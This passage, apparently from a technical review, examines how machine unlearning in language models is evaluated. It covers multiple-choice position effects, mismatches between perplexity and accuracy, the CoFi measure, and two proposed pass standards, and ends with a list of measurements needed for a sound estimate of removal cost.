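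An unlearned model that answers "I don't know" to a multiple-choice question may be choosing the option's position rather than admitting ignorance. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) added "I don't know" as option E to the WMDP biology questions. Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods such as NPO chose it far more often than others did, but they chose E about as often when its text was "I like the weather in California". With the option in a random position, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time. For SimNPO, the figures were 20.77% and 19.87%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so these models had been choosing E for its position. Gu and colleagues suggest that the training had taught them to avoid the letters A to D.

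Multiple-choice tests also don't measure what a model writes when it no longer knows the answer. When Gu and colleagues asked the biology questions without options, the RMU model declined to answer or said it was unsure only 1.36% of the time, compared with 1.85% for the original model. It made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. Further training to say "I don't know" raised the refusal rate to 63.41%, but the model refused both the first time and when asked again on only 26.17% of questions. Neither MMLU nor WMDP measures invented medical facts, which might matter more to a user than a small drop on MMLU.

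### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They measured perplexity on hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also measured accuracy on WMDP and on three neighbouring MMLU subjects: virology, college biology and computer security.

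The table gives five of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The perplexity columns show the factor by which perplexity rose, mostly rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the accuracy columns show the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original score. DPO trains a model to prefer one response to another. SPUL works mainly by learning 20 artificial tokens to put in front of every input.

| Method | Perplexity, hazardous text | Perplexity, neighbouring text | Perplexity, WikiText | Fall in WMDP accuracy (%) | Fall in neighbouring accuracy (%) |
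|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 10⁴ | 10² | 1.0 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| NPO | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 1.1 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 10³¹ | 10²⁸ | 1.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SPUL | 10³³ | 10³³ | 10²⁹ | 55.1 | 59.0 |

RMU did no apparent damage to perplexity on WikiText, but the model lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on neighbouring subjects. Perplexity on neighbouring text is also a poor guide to accuracy. It rose far more with DPO than with RMU, but accuracy fell much less. DPO's 6.6% relative fall in accuracy is about 5 percentage points, or six of the 120 questions, so it could be mostly noise. The mismatch between perplexity and accuracy may arise because long passages resemble the forget text and trigger the disruption, while short exam questions often do not.

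Missing knowledge alone can't explain perplexities this high. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would have a perplexity of about 128,000, or a loss of 11.8 nats. DPO raised the loss on neighbouring text by about 64 nats. A retrained network could always spread its probability evenly, so at least four fifths of that rise must be mismatch, by the same reasoning that gave a minimum for scrubbed models.

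Ataee and Triantafillou used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of news articles. Perplexity rose by a factor of about 10⁵⁴ on the articles, on other news and on WikiText, leaving the model useless for any kind of text. With the same method and learning rate, unlearning facts about fictional authors raised perplexity on those facts by a factor of only 1.3 and hardly changed it on WikiText. The damage measured on one forget set may therefore be a poor predictor of the damage on another.

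A model can retain knowledge even when its benchmark accuracy collapses. After gradient ascent on the WMDP subjects, Zephyr-7B scored 26.3% on the rest of MMLU, close to chance. Fine-tuning it on 50 documents from the forget set raised that score to 54.5%. Those documents could not have taught the model law or history, so most of the lost accuracy must have come from damage that was easy to repair.

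Perplexity can also rise while the model's top-ranked token stays the same. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.9 to 0.08, perplexity on that token rises about 11-fold, but the token still ranks first as long as every other token has a probability below 0.08. A multiple-choice score would not change, because it depends only on the ranking.

Ataee and Triantafillou report what may be a case of this. On the news articles, SPUL raised perplexity 11 to 24 times in two Llama models, while their own measure, CoFi, changed by less than 1%. CoFi compares how sensitive the loss is to each weight before and after unlearning:

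$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right], \qquad \text{CoFi shift} = \frac{\lVert F - F' \rVert}{\lVert F \rVert}$$

They interpret CoFi as responding only when the ranking of the correct answer changes, which would mean that SPUL left the rankings unchanged. But CoFi's formula uses gradients, not rankings. In the example above, the gradient on the right token's score would grow from 0.1 to 0.92 in size, so CoFi should change a lot even though the ranking does not. A flat CoFi alongside such a large rise in perplexity is puzzling, and it may mean that the two measurements treated SPUL's artificial tokens differently. Settling whether SPUL changed the rankings would require directly counting how often the right token ranks first.

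CoFi can't replace accuracy tests. For each of the 12 methods, Ataee and Triantafillou compared the change on the hazardous subjects with the change on neighbouring subjects, once using CoFi and once using accuracy. Across the methods, the results of the two comparisons were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13).

### Two proposed standards

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 documents and then tried to make them forget 200. An unlearned model passed only if its perplexity rose by no more than 10%, both on the documents it should keep and on documents it had never seen. They applied this limit separately to each of three training runs.

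The model also had to pass two tests of forgetting. The first checks whether anyone can still tell from its loss on a document that the document was in the training set. The second compares its changes in loss with those of a model retrained without the 200 documents. The loss on the forgotten documents must rise at least half as much as it does with retraining, and the loss on the kept ones must change by no more than a fifth of that amount.

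Four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent tried on scientific abstracts passed the first test on average but failed the perplexity limit, raising perplexity on the kept documents by factors of 12.74 to 49 million. At one gentler setting, the average over three runs met the limits on both perplexity and the changes in loss, but only one of the three models met both. None of the settings tried for the three unlearning methods passed every test.

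Even so, a 10% limit on the rise in perplexity is fairly loose for a large general model. It allows loss to rise by 0.095 nats, slightly more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code. On the illustrative curve used earlier for filtering, that is a 1.9-fold slowdown. A model can also meet the limit on a broad average while getting much worse at one subject. If a subject makes up 3.7% of the text, its loss could rise by 2.6 nats, which multiplies its perplexity by 13, before the average reached the limit. To protect neighbouring subjects, a developer would have to apply the limit to each one separately.

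Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, instead combine forgetting and general performance in a single score. They first correct both for guessing. With $A$ for accuracy as a fraction, the score for hazardous knowledge is

$$S = \left(1 - \frac{A_{\text{WMDP}} - 0.25}{0.75}\right) \times \frac{A_{\text{MMLU}} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

They limit each factor to between 0 and 1. A model that has forgotten everything scores zero, because its MMLU accuracy is at chance.

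The score is hard to interpret without the original model's value. The four models that Atil and colleagues tested scored 0.27 to 0.30 before any unlearning, because they already got many WMDP questions wrong. Forgetting can also offset general damage in the score. A model with 55% on WMDP and 62.5% on MMLU scores 0.30. If unlearning lowers those results to 25% and 51%, the score rises to 0.35, even though the model has lost 11.5 points on MMLU. Forgetting cannot offset damage under the 10% limit. That limit also applies to perplexity instead of accuracy, so a developer could reasonably use both measures.

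Both standards depend on knowing what a model without the knowledge would score. Atil and colleagues assume 25%, although always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Gulati and Wunder found a similar problem with a test based on book excerpts, in which a score of 0.5 means that a model's losses give no sign of which excerpts were deleted. A model retrained without the deleted excerpts should have scored 0.5, but it scored 0.257 when the comparison excerpts came from a different set of books. When they came from the same set, the score was 0.523.

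### What a sound cost estimate needs

To estimate the cost of a removal, researchers need several measurements of the same model:

- The loss before and after on the forget set, on each neighbouring subject and on unrelated text, reported separately. The distribution over tokens should accompany each average, to show whether a few extreme values dominate it.
- The same losses after calibration, and again after brief retraining on harmless text with the removal still in place. The difference gives a rough estimate of mismatch, provided a further test confirms that retraining has not brought the knowledge back.
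- Accuracy by subject, with the options in several orders, in cloze form and in written answers. A standard error of 2 points takes about 600 questions, and MMLU has only 166 on virology, so a precise estimate needs questions from other tests as well.
- The scores of a model that never learned the material, or the closest available substitute. For concept erasure, a random edit of matching size serves as a further control.
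- The change caused by ordinary training. When Gulati and Wunder trained their models on 200 new documents without deleting anything, the loss on the forget set still moved by 6% to 13% of the change that real deletion caused.
- A test of how much of the removed knowledge is recoverable, so that a low cost can be compared with the amount actually removed.
- Several independent runs of the removal, each judged on all of these measures before anyone averages them.
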